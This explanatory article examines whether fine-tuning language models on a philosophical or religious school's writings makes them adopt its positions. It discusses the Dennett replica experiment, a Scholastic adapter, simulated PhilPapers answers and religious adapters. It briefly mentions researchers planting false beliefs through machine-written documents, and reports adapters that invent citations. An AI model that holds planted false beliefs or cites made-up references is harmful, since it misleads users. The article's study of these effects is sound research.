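# Does fine-tuning a language model on one philosophical school's writings make it adopt the school's positions?

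## What fine-tuning does, and what it would mean for a model to hold a position

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of text, called a corpus. Companies do it to make a model better at legal work or to give it a house style. A few researchers and hobbyists have done it with philosophy and theology, using the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, the works of Aquinas and Augustine, or the books of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

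A model fine-tuned on the Stoics tends to sound like them, writing about fortune, reason and the things that lie in our power. It is harder to tell whether the model has also adopted their positions, because it can produce a school's sentences without those sentences affecting its other answers. Few experiments address this question directly, and those are small and mostly date from 2026. Much of the useful evidence comes from related work in which other kinds of narrow training changed a model's views on facts or morals.

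### How a model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) uses the example "The cat sat on the", after which a model gives some probability to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each of the model's many layers updates that list using information from the tokens before it. The model then uses the last token's final list to predict the next token. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

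These computations depend on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. In the first phase, pre-training, developers feed the model a very large amount of existing text. At each token, the training program computes an error, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. In the second phase, post-training, developers turn the base model into a chatbot by training it on conversations between a user and an assistant and reinforcing the answers that people or other models rate highly.

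Fine-tuning on a school's books continues the same training procedure on a new corpus. It can change all the weights, but small projects often train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. LoRA leaves each original matrix W, a large table of weights, unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA instead of W. Only B and A change during training. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1 per cent as many. QLoRA is the same method with the original model stored at low precision, so that it fits on a cheaper graphics card. Removing the adapter restores the starting model.

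The form of the corpus also matters. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022), in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on Dennett's works as running text. They removed headers, footnotes and bibliographies, split the rest into portions of at most 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), and trained the model to produce each portion from an empty prompt. They also trained a version to produce each portion from the one before it, but it did not perform appreciably better. Either way, this training teaches a model to continue a book and gives it no practice in answering someone who asks whether the book is right.

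Philosophers' books also contain views that their authors don't hold. Dennett often sets out other philosophers' views, and Strasser and colleagues foresaw that their model might attribute those views to him. The problem is worse with the Scholastics. Each article of Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae* opens with arguments for the side he is about to reject, and the training program treats those sentences the same way as the ones he believed.

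Training on question-and-answer pairs avoids that problem. A person or another model turns the treatise into questions and answers, and the model is trained to give those answers as the assistant in a conversation. This directly trains it to assert the school's view when a user asks. But the pairs reflect their writer's interpretation of the treatise, and the model may learn only to give this kind of answer to this kind of question.

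Training on statements alone can also change a model's behavior. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German" but on no examples of German replies. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model responded in German. Those sentences were about the assistant, whereas a Stoic treatise is about the world and its human reader, and nothing in it implies that a chatbot is a Stoic.

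### Why the untuned model matters

Before fine-tuning, a modern language model has already been trained on several translations of the Stoics and on their critics, including Plutarch's essay on Stoic self-contradictions, Cicero's dialogues, and many student papers on both. It can write like Seneca on request. Fine-tuning may therefore make an existing voice more likely without teaching the model anything, so the first comparison for any tuned model is with the untuned model it started from.

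Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic discuss a strict form of this idea under the name "fine-tuning = conditioning". On that view, a model implicitly assigns probabilities to who is writing a text. Each training example raises the probability of the writers more likely to have produced it and lowers that of the others, much as in Bayes' rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the writer is a Stoic, and that a Stoic is ten times as likely as any other writer to produce each training passage. The odds are about even after three passages and about 1,000 to 1 after six, though the training has added no information about Stoicism.

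Marks and colleagues think the strict view is somewhat too strong. They cite work in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seem to have acquired skill from scratch, but also a study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, which supports the strict view. Fine-tuning on philosophy seems to fit the conditioning view better than fine-tuning on chess does, because a model needs no new ability to assert that money does not matter.

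The picture also suggests that tuning could bring in more than the corpus contains. Human traits, tastes and opinions go together in writing, so a little text can imply a whole character. In *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, the blogger guive gave a model a 300-word description of a fictional woman who was half French, and it began to talk about wine and cheese in its first reply. With the full text of the story in the prompt, it answered as she would even in situations far from the plot. This is one writer's impression, and it comes from prompting rather than fine-tuning. But it suggests that tuning on a small Stoic corpus might produce the popular caricature of a Stoic as a man who feels nothing, even though the ancient school held that the sage could feel joy.

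Researchers use "persona" to mean the kind of speaker a model writes as. Fine-tuning can change the persona in ways unrelated to doctrine. Old moralising prose of any school could make a model's answers graver and less hedged, and an unhedged answer is easy to mistake for a conviction. A good experiment therefore includes a control model, trained in the same way on a similar amount of text from the same period and in a similar style, but without the school's teaching.

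### Four things a tuned model may do

A text's register is its style of writing, including its vocabulary, syntax and period style. An answer's position is the claims it contains about what is true or right, whatever its register. These terms help distinguish four things a tuned model may do, which can be illustrated with a single question.

Suppose a user asks a Stoic-tuned model in ordinary modern English, "I lost my savings last month. Has that really harmed me, or does it only feel that way?" The ancient Stoics would say it has not, because they taught that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. They classed money as a "preferred indifferent", which a sensible person will look after but whose absence does not make a life worse.

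The model may simply imitate the school's style. It might tell a user who has fallen into poverty that Fortune lends and never gives, and that a grievous evil has befallen them, which they must now bear like a soldier at his post. This sounds like Seneca but contradicts him, because he did not count poverty as an evil.

The fine-tuned model's answer may report the school's view, explaining that the Stoics consider wealth an indifferent and so would deny that losing it is a harm. This report is correct, but it does not commit the model to any position, and the untuned model could very likely have written it.

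When a user has lost their savings, a model fine-tuned on Stoic writings may speak as a member of the school and say, "We who follow Zeno hold that you have lost nothing that was truly yours." Here the model is expressing the position as part of a role. If the user then asks it to drop the role and give its own answer, it may reply that losing one's savings is of course harmful and suggest a debt adviser.

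Or it may hold the position and express it in its own plain words. It could tell a user who has lost their savings that the next few years will be harder and that rebuilding the savings is worth the effort. It could add that the loss has not made the user a worse person, and that becoming a worse person is the only real harm. That answer uses no Stoic terms, and a reader who had never heard of the school could still disagree with it.

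Weaker answers can be mistaken for the Stoic position that losing money is not a harm. "Money isn't everything", for example, implies that the loss is a small harm. Advice to insure one's house, however, is consistent with Stoicism, because a Stoic can consider a loss unwelcome without considering it harmful. A researcher who scores such answers has to know the doctrine well enough to make that distinction. A model can also adopt the explanatory frame of its training texts, meaning the concepts they use to explain things, without adopting their position. A model tuned on astronomy from before Copernicus might explain the sky with celestial spheres and still put the sun at the centre.

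A model has a stated commitment to a position if it affirms the position when asked directly. It has an implied commitment if the position shows in its answers or choices on matters that the training texts never discuss. For example, a model that holds the Stoic position ought to judge a trader who stayed rich through a small, undiscovered fraud worse off than one who went bankrupt honestly, even when the user has not mentioned philosophy. A model internalises a position, in the strong sense, if it holds that position across registers, topics and choices, and under challenge.

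### What would count as believing it

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can hold a position at all, and the disagreement affects what an experiment should look for.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* treats a belief as a pattern of dispositions, with nothing deeper behind it. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, for example, is disposed to call them hideous when asked, refuse to wear them, recoil at the sight of them and think a little less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. The kind of brain that supports the pattern does not matter. But the pattern includes conscious feeling, which few people think present models have, so Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief*" for the pattern without the feeling.

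Schwitzgebel gives five conditions for a model to have the belief* that P. It would consistently output P, or something equivalent, when asked directly. It would often do so when P bears on some other question. It would rarely deny P or profess ignorance of it. When P implies something that matters to the text it is about to write, it would commonly draw that conclusion. All of this would be fairly stable unless new evidence against P turned up. By this standard, a model that affirms Stoic doctrine when speaking as Seneca and denies it a moment later when speaking as itself does not believe* the doctrine. In early 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that models generally failed these conditions, except on widely shared common knowledge such as the capital of France. For example, ChatGPT 4.5 would sometimes rank waffles above eggs and sometimes the reverse.

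A more sceptical view is that a model only ever plays parts. According to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), the system has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that, because each token is chosen partly by chance, the model is better thought of as playing every character that fits the conversation so far at once, rather than one fixed character. On this view, fine-tuning a model on Stoic writings narrows the range of characters it plays but does not give it Stoic beliefs of its own.

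The role-play view explains a good deal, including why one model can argue either side of a question with equal fluency. But it doesn't settle the practical question, because a tuned model that hasn't been assigned a part still answers as some character, and that character either regards lost savings as a harm or doesn't. Marks and colleagues take roughly this view. They are wary of ascribing beliefs to the network but willing to ascribe them to the Assistant, the character whose replies it generates, as readers do with characters in a novel. *Fictionalism about Personas* defends a similar view against two rivals, that the model really has the persona's mental states and that it simulates them.

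The philosopher David Chalmers goes further, arguing in an exchange quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* that Anthropic's chatbot Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, replied with a transcript in which the model continues John F. Kennedy's lines and gives his year of birth. It would be odd to say that the model realises Kennedy, and Lindsey wanted to know what makes the assistant different.

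One possible difference is that post-training can affect what a model writes outside the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose a task. Heads meant an easy probability problem, and tails meant code for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave each side about even odds. Marks and colleagues do not think that findings like this settle how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains. But the findings do show that a trained preference can appear where no one has asked the assistant character to speak, which is what an implied commitment would look like.

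*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a modest position between the sceptics and Chalmers. It argues that everyday practice gives us a reason, which evidence can defeat, to ascribe undemanding states such as beliefs to models, but that consciousness calls for much more caution. Chalmers attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to models in the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*.

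In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria that a model's internal state should meet before anyone calls it belief-like. The state should be accurate on settled matters, and it should be coherent, both logically and when a sentence is reworded. It should also work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. They point out that accuracy is little help in much of philosophy, where claims such as "humans have free will" have no agreed answer to check against. The Stoic claim about savings has no agreed answer either, so a test of whether a model believes it has to rely on the other three criteria.

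Their demonstration of why coherence matters also applies to fine-tuned models. An earlier team had trained probes, small separate programs that read a model's internal numbers and predict whether it treats a sentence as true. The probes scored above 80 per cent on common facts. When the test set included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the score fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the probes had been tracking something other than truth. A tuned model shows the same defect in its answers if it agrees that losing money is no harm and agrees just as readily that it is one. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the internal methods are too fragile to rely on without behavioural evidence. Since the question here is about what a model will assert and choose, behaviour is the natural place to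 begin.

How far a model's answers hang together is something that researchers can measure. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they put 16 separate prompts to the model, three asking how likely something was and 13 asking for a decision. They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief about the case, and that it governed each decision j by the rule

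logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Since β is positive, a stronger belief can only make the action more likely. If a model's answers were a jumble, no value of z would fit them all.

The fit was good for the most capable models. When Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest, they ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. In the best models, a single direct request for a probability captured over 90 per cent of that predictive power. Weak models did much worse on both measures, and their decisions changed when the same problem was framed as a bet. Schwitzgebel's complaint that answers are unstable is therefore out of date for strong models on questions like these. It may still hold for a small tuned model, whose direct answers may then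 be a poor guide to its choices. Smolin and Wilder used factual questions with right answers, and it remains open whether their results extend to doctrines about the good.

They also found that about half of the variation in a model's answers to one case depended on which line of reasoning it happened to write out first. Two conversations with the same model can therefore arrive at different views, which raises the question of who would hold the position. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, regard three candidates as strongest: the model as it runs in a single conversation, a persona within that conversation, and a persona that belongs to the model across conversations. The third is the most relevant for school-tuned models, since an adapter alters weights that every conversation shares. An experimenter therefore has to ask the same question many times, in fresh conversations,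 and see how much the answers vary.

### Six tests

These accounts define belief differently, but much the same evidence is relevant to all of them. Researchers have planted false claims in models by training them on machine-written documents, then used several of the following tests to measure how deeply the models hold the planted beliefs.

1. Plain-language questions. The experimenter asks about the school's doctrine in modern English, without its vocabulary or its name, and asks the reverse of each question too. This tests stated commitments, and it catches a model that has picked up only the register.

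2. Unstated implications. The questions concern matters that the corpus never raises, such as whether a court that compensates fraud victims is repairing an injury to them. The difficulty is to find implications that really follow. Ancient Stoics disagreed among themselves about some of them.

3. Choices. The model has to decide something, for instance which of two job offers a friend should take when the better-paid one involves a little deceit. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, offer a usable design. Their models choose between two profiles with graded attributes, and the researchers compare the attribute that a model names as most important with its actual choices.

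4. Resistance to challenge. The experimenter argues back over several turns, perhaps with Aristotle's remark that only someone talking nonsense would call a good man on the rack happy. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, put models under this kind of conversational pressure in five subject areas, and Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 held out in all five. Stubbornness is not the aim, since Schwitzgebel's conditions allow a believer* to give way to new evidence. A model that drops the doctrine after one sceptical reply, however, was probably only reciting it.

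5. Persistence. The experimenter trains the tuned model further on ordinary, unrelated text and then repeats the questions.

6. Comparison with a control model. The untuned model and the control model face every question that the tuned model faces. If the untuned model already denies in three answers out of ten that lost savings are a harm, four out of ten after tuning is weak evidence of anything, and if the control model has moved just as far, the Stoics had nothing to do with it.

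## Models trained to answer as Dennett, or as Aquinas and Augustine

In the early 2020s, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a small team of researchers digital copies of his books and papers to fine-tune a language model on. The team knew of no earlier published attempt to do this with one philosopher's whole body of work. They ran their main experiment in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, using OpenAI's GPT-3, which is now several generations old. The experiment tested whether the fine-tuned model could pass for Dennett among people who knew his work. It could not settle whether the model held his views, though some readers have treated it as if it did.

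### The Dennett experiment

Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3 on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. Dennett wrote short answers to ten philosophical questions. The team put the same questions to the tuned model in the form of an interview with Dennett, and collected four answers to each question without selecting for quality. Participants saw the five answers to a question together and tried to identify Dennett's, so a random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time. The team predicted that experts on Dennett would be right 80 per cent of the time.

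The 25 experts were right 51 per cent of the time, and 302 readers of philosophy blogs were right 48 per cent of the time. Another 98 ordinary participants had to say which answer came from a human philosopher. They picked it 1.2 times out of five on average, compared with one out of five for guessing.

Each question had four machine answers alongside Dennett's own. An average machine answer drew about 12 per cent of the experts' choices, a quarter of what Dennett's answer drew. But on two of the ten questions, the experts chose a particular machine answer more often than his.

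One of those two questions was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Schwitzgebel (2025) returned to it three years later in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*. (DigiDan was the team's name for the model.) Eleven of the 25 experts chose the same answer from the model, which was that we could build such a robot, that some existing robots already had beliefs, and that the roboticist Rodney Brooks's machines were examples. Only five experts chose Dennett's answer, in which he denied that present machines have beliefs, because they cannot act on them, and joked that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby.

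The experts had good reason for their choice. For most of his career, Dennett argued that having beliefs just means being something whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing beliefs to it, and he included chess computers. He grew sceptical about AI only in his last years, and his late writings make up a small part of the corpus. Training gave sentences from the 1980s and the 2020s equal weight, so the model reproduced the view that filled the most pages. Schwitzgebel calls such a replica a snapshot, or an average, of a person's output over time. When a reader of his post suggested giving recent writings more weight, Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible but warned that weighting a small body of text too heavily can make a model's output strange or unstable.

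At least some of the time, the tuned model stated Dennett's best-known positions accurately enough for experts to recognise them, so fine-tuning can pass on some of a philosopher's content, not only his manner. Looking back, Schwitzgebel thought the model had caught Dennett's content better than his style, because its prose lacked his wit.

### Why passing for Dennett is not agreeing with him

Schwitzgebel and colleagues showed that a tuned model could write short philosophical answers that experts often mistook for Dennett's. They denied that the model held Dennett's opinions, and that they had run a Turing test, in which a judge converses freely with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Some later summaries claim more. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in the sciences and humanities, takes the result to show that models can "convincingly replicate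 philosophical reasoning", particularly for non-specialists. But participants judged single paragraphs, and a paragraph can persuade them by repeating a conclusion that Dennett reached by reasoning, however the model produced it.

The guessing experiment rewarded answers that sounded like things Dennett had already written. A program that answered every question by printing a suitable paragraph from his books would hold no views, yet experts who had not memorised the books could hardly tell its answers from his. Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's who built a replica of him, describes a trade-off between fidelity to the original texts and novelty. A replica with perfect fidelity can only quote. Commitments that the texts imply but don't state can show only in novel answers, where the model has nothing to quote.

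The interview format also matters because it made Dennett the next speaker, so the team collected only answers given in the role of Dennett. The team did not test how the model would answer questions about robots with no name attached to the reply. That would be hard to test with GPT-3, a base model with no assistant character.

The model was also inconsistent. In pilot work with a version of the full-size model, Strasser and colleagues asked it four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, meaning felt experience. Two answers amounted to "probably yes" and two to "no" or "probably no". Dennett thought machines could be conscious in principle, but that the phrase "phenomenal consciousness" is confused even when people apply it to humans. None of the four answers combined those points. By Dennett's own older standard, we can credit a system with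 a belief if doing so helps us predict what it does, but crediting this model with a definite view on machine consciousness would have predicted about half of its answers.

Some of that variation comes from chance in the choice of words, which a setting called temperature controls. At low temperatures, a model keeps to its likeliest words. Strasser and colleagues noticed that low settings seemed to make their smaller pilot models give more bland and evasive answers, such as ones that began by saying there is no easy answer to the question. At least in those models, the likeliest reply was a generic hedge rather than a clear statement of Dennett's view.

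Participants never saw answers from GPT-3 without fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their guesses how much of the resemblance came from fine-tuning. GPT-3's training data probably already included a good deal of writing by and about Dennett. In the pilot, a smaller version of GPT-3 gave much worse answers before fine-tuning than after, but this was an informal impression. Strasser and colleagues judged the better of the fine-tuned answers nearly as good as a first-year student's account of Dennett's views. They also foresaw that a model might seem to represent his views, even to experts, without doing so.

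### A Scholastic adapter made at home

By 2026 one person could run a project of this kind on a desktop computer. Pablo Leyva, who posts as pleyva2004 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, published four adapters that make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chatbot from the Chinese company Alibaba, answer in the manner of Thomas Aquinas and Augustine. The adapters hold 2.6 million trainable weights, 0.034 per cent of the total, and Leyva trained them on a single Apple machine.

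In the notes to *scholastic-llm SFT-v2 @ iter 800 (Phase 2 final)*, Leyva describes cutting passages from Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*, Augustine's *Confessions* and *City of God*, and the 1992 *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, an official summary of doctrine in numbered paragraphs. He gave the passages to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with instructions to write questions and answers in a scholastic style, with citations to the Catechism. He then trained Qwen on the resulting 377 pairs rather than on the books themselves, so Qwen learned from Claude's imitation of Aquinas, which depended on Claude's understanding of the doctrine.

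Leyva asked each version ten new philosophical questions. A program scored every answer from 0 to 3 on four items by searching for keywords and patterns. The maximum score is therefore 30 for each item and 120 for the whole rubric.

| Rubric item | Untuned Qwen | Best version (400 steps) | Longer training (800 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers of the *Summa*'s style | 3 | 21 | 15 |
| Augustine's autobiographical voice | 0 | 7 | 13 |
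| Citations of Catechism paragraphs | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Structure, such as objections and replies | 16 | 22 | 18 |
| Total | 19 | 68 | 64 |

The total rose from 19 to 68 in the best version. Leyva's first adapter, trained on 83 pairs, also scored 68, so more than four times as much data did not raise the total. Longer training made the answers more like Augustine's and less like Aquinas's, which Leyva attributes to mild overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely.

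A second total counts only the stronger of the two voices in each answer, so that a model isn't penalised for using only one. The best version scores 68 on both totals, which can happen only if no answer scored on both voices. The adapter had apparently learned both voices but used one per answer.

These numbers don't measure whether an answer agrees with Catholic teaching. One of Leyva's example prompts is "Is the soul immortal?" Paragraph 366 of the Catechism teaches that God creates each soul directly and that it does not perish at death. An answer that says the soul dies with the body, followed by "CCC 366", earns marks for citation even though it contradicts that paragraph. An answer that says in ordinary English that God makes each soul and that it outlives the body earns no citation marks if it cites nothing. Similarly, an answer can earn marks for the *Summa*'s style by opening with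 "I answer that" and then deny anything Aquinas believed.

Leyva writes that the rubric measures surface form and not theological correctness, that nobody has judged the answers by hand, and that many of the citations do not match the content of the paragraphs they name. The adapter learned that an answer of this kind contains a number in a certain place. If it had learned doctrine together with its sources, the numbers would usually lead to the right paragraphs. Other makers of religious adapters report the same thing. The developer of *the galilean 7b*, which imitates the language of the King James gospels, calls it "a model of a register" and warns that it invents references.

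The adapter may still have Catholic positions. Its training pairs present the school's answers as the assistant's own, and 377 such answers may well have changed its claims about the soul or God. The rubric cannot detect such a change, but plain-language questions could, such as whether anything of a person survives death.

### Do the views fit together as philosophers' views do?

Both projects evaluated each answer separately. But a person who accepts one of a school's positions is more likely to accept certain others. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) tested whether language models reproduce the strength of these connections among real philosophers.

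Shi and Haupt used the PhilPapers Survey, a questionnaire of 100 questions on the main disputes in philosophy, which 1,785 philosophers answered in 2020. They collected the survey answers of 277 philosophers, along with public profiles listing each one's specialisms, interests and doctorate. They gave each profile to a model and asked it to answer the survey as that philosopher. They tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a tuned version of one of the six. They placed every answer on a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept).

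The models treated a philosopher's specialism as a strong guide to his or her views. In the 2020 survey, the strongest correlation between a specialism and a view was 0.29 (0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one), between metaphysics and a robust form of realism. The strongest correlation the models produced was 0.93. GPT-5.1 answered almost as if every philosopher of biology must think that a person is a living organism and survives exactly as long as that organism does, but the survey shows no significant link between that specialism and that view. The comparison with 0.29 is a little unfair, because extreme correlations are more likely in small groups. Among the 277 philosophers themselves, the strongest correlation was 0.57.

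In another of their examples, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers in the 2020 survey to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the models' answers, the gap averaged 69 points. Those answers largely equated studying Aristotle with agreeing with him. After training on Aristotle, a model might well apply the same link to itself and answer as an Aristotelian because it predicts that a speaker steeped in Aristotle would. Shi and Haupt did not test this.

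The models were sometimes right, as when GPT-5.1 reproduced the link between specialising in philosophy of religion and theism. In the survey, 78 per cent of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, far more than in the rest of the profession.

Part of the exaggeration follows from the design. Shi and Haupt varied only the profile between simulated philosophers and ran the models at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness. Almost all the variety in the answers therefore had to come from the profile. Real philosophers also differ in upbringing, teachers and temperament, none of which appears on a web page. But the design does not force a model to give every philosopher the same answer, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on ten of the 100 questions. Across all the models, the spread of answers to a typical question was 1.4 to 2.4 times smaller than among the philosophers.

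### What training on preferences changed

Shi and Haupt also tried to correct one of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, by fine-tuning it with direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Instead of a corpus, DPO uses pairs of answers to the same question, a chosen one and a rejected one, and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. For a question x with chosen answer c and rejected answer r, the error is

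−log σ( β · [ log( π(c|x) / π₀(c|x) ) − log( π(r|x) / π₀(r|x) ) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to it, β is a small constant, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The square bracket measures how far the model has moved from the reference towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. If the model starts out identical to the reference, the bracket starts at zero and the error at −log ½, or about 0.69. As the bracket grows, the error and the adjustments to the weights shrink towards zero, so training has little further effect once the model favours the chosen answers much more strongly than the reference does.

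Shi and Haupt used positions that philosophers had taken in the survey as the chosen answers. They made each rejected answer by reversing the position, so that "accept" became "reject". This gave them 3,434 training examples. The two answers in each pair differed in position but not in style, so the model could not learn a difference in style instead.

After training, Llama's average error on applied ethics questions fell from 0.54 to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its error on the philosophy of religion fell from 0.69 to 0.32. On the philosophy of science and on logic, where it had done well before, the error rose slightly. But the simulated philosophers became more alike. The spread of their answers, already too small, shrank by a third, and on 15 questions they all gave the same reply. The model may have learned the profession's most common answer to many questions and given it to every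 simulated philosopher, which would explain both changes. Shi and Haupt suggest that the model may have fitted its examples too closely, that there were too few examples, or that DPO itself pushes a model towards a single "correct" position, but they did not run experiments to decide between these explanations.

After tuning, Llama's views were correlated with one another about as strongly as philosophers' views are, but mostly between the wrong pairs of questions. Shi and Haupt compared the proportions of strong and weak correlations in the model with those among philosophers, and found that tuning cut the gap by 60 per cent. They also checked whether the same pairs of questions went together in both. On that measure, where 1 would be a perfect match, the model rose only from 0.064 to 0.083. A model that had adopted a school's positions as a system would have to reproduce particular links,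 such as the tendency of physicalist philosophers to be atheists (a correlation of about 0.52).

Leyva also tried DPO on the Scholastic adapter, and he reports in *scholastic-llm DPO-v3* that it failed. The chosen answers were 50 replies from the adapter, and the rejected answers were the untuned Qwen's replies to the same questions. Training started from the adapter, with the untuned Qwen as the reference model. Because the adapter already favoured its own replies by a wide margin, the bracket in the formula was large from the first step and the error was 0.000, which left nothing to adjust. The rubric total stayed at 64.

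Even with better settings, this training would not have taught doctrine. A reply in Scholastic style and a reply from an ordinary chatbot differ most obviously in style, so a model can learn to prefer the Scholastic one regardless of what either asserts. To teach doctrine, each pair would need two equally Scholastic replies, one orthodox and one heretical. In work on animal welfare, researchers have matched vocabulary in this way to separate it from the position expressed.

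### The views that models express before tuning

Language models give philosophical answers even before fine-tuning on a school's texts. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how David Freeborn, a philosopher at the university's London campus, gave the 2020 PhilPapers Survey to a range of leading models. He asked for the models' own answers, not those of a particular philosopher. Most models agreed with one another even on questions that divide philosophers, which surprised him because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as having very different outlooks. The models favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, whereas roughly half of the philosophers in the survey sided with eating meat. Their answers generally resembled those of people in the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which emphasize probabilistic reasoning and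 doing the most good.

An older and smaller trial, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, asked five models from early 2025 how they would answer the survey's questions "if you had opinions on them". DeepSeek-R1, since superseded, accepted that numbers exist as abstract objects, held that beauty is largely subjective, and said that time has no privileged present. It also said it would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one to minimise harm.

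Freeborn doubts that we should call such answers beliefs, since models often play a part that the prompt suggests and may shift when a user argues with them. A reader comment under *llms views on philosophy 2026* (2026) describes such a shift. The reader copied replies back and forth between GPT-5, which defended moral realism (the view that there are moral facts), and Claude Opus 4.1, which opposed it, until Opus conceded. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that a model's view may be unsettled even before it is fine-tuned on a school's writings.

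These starting views determine which questions can reveal an effect of tuning. The trolley problem is a poor test of a Scholastic adapter because many Catholic moralists would also allow turning the trolley. They rely on the principle of double effect, which they trace to Aquinas and which sometimes permits harm that one foresees but does not intend. The tuned and untuned models could therefore give the same verdict for different reasons. Eating meat is a better test because the Catechism and Aquinas both permit killing animals for food, while the models that Freeborn tested lean the other way. If the untuned Qwen does too, a user could ask it and the adapter, in plain English, whether it is wrong to eat pork. An adapter that had taken on Catholic teaching should answer that it is not wrong in itself. One that had taken on only the register might condemn the meal in the style of the *Summa*,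 and the two answers would get the same marks under Leyva's rubric.

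## Models trained on the texts or habits of one religion

Religions are useful for experiments because they disagree on many practical questions, such as whether to eat pork. A researcher can fine-tune several copies of one model in the same way, using the texts or habits of a different religion for each, and compare the copies with one another and with the untuned model. Copies that have adopted their religions' positions should disagree where the religions do.

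Two projects from 2026 trained language models on religious material. One used the writings of five religions. The other used short first-person statements about how a devout person eats, dresses, prays and spends money, and left out what that person believes.

### Six Llamas

*Six Llamas*, a paper from April 2026, comes closest to a direct test of whether a tradition's writings change a model's moral answers. The researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Shi and Haupt tuned on survey answers, and trained five LoRA adapters, one each on Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Hindu and Buddhist texts. The religious texts came to about 100 million tokens, many times what Dennett published. They put 17 ethical prompts to the five tuned models and the untuned one at ten temperature settings.

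Every model gave the same answer to the trolley problem, but their answers diverged on contested questions. The untuned model was the most consistent of the six, with a score of 88.3 per cent.

The 17 prompts are probably the ones listed in full in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026), since the two teams share members. Six of those are classic dilemmas, including two versions of the trolley problem and a lifeboat with one seat too few. Seven ask for a position on American policy, covering abortion, immigration, gun control, health care, welfare, taxes on the wealthy and the country's role in the world. The other four are about ethics in general, one of which asks the model how it was trained to process morality.

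If *Six Llamas* did use this set, few of its questions could show that a model had adopted a religion's doctrine. No scripture discusses American gun law, for example. If an adapter changed the model's answer on gun law, the new answer might reflect something the training texts imply, but it might equally reflect a prediction of a typical American believer's politics, much as the models in Shi and Haupt's study treated people who study Aristotle as agreeing with him.

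Abortion is a better subject because Catholic teaching forbids a direct abortion even when the pregnancy threatens the woman's life, while Orthodox Jewish law requires one in that case. But Dasdan's prompt is about whether abortion should be legal or illegal in all or most cases, so a model that had adopted the Catholic position and one that had adopted the Orthodox Jewish position could both choose "illegal in most cases".

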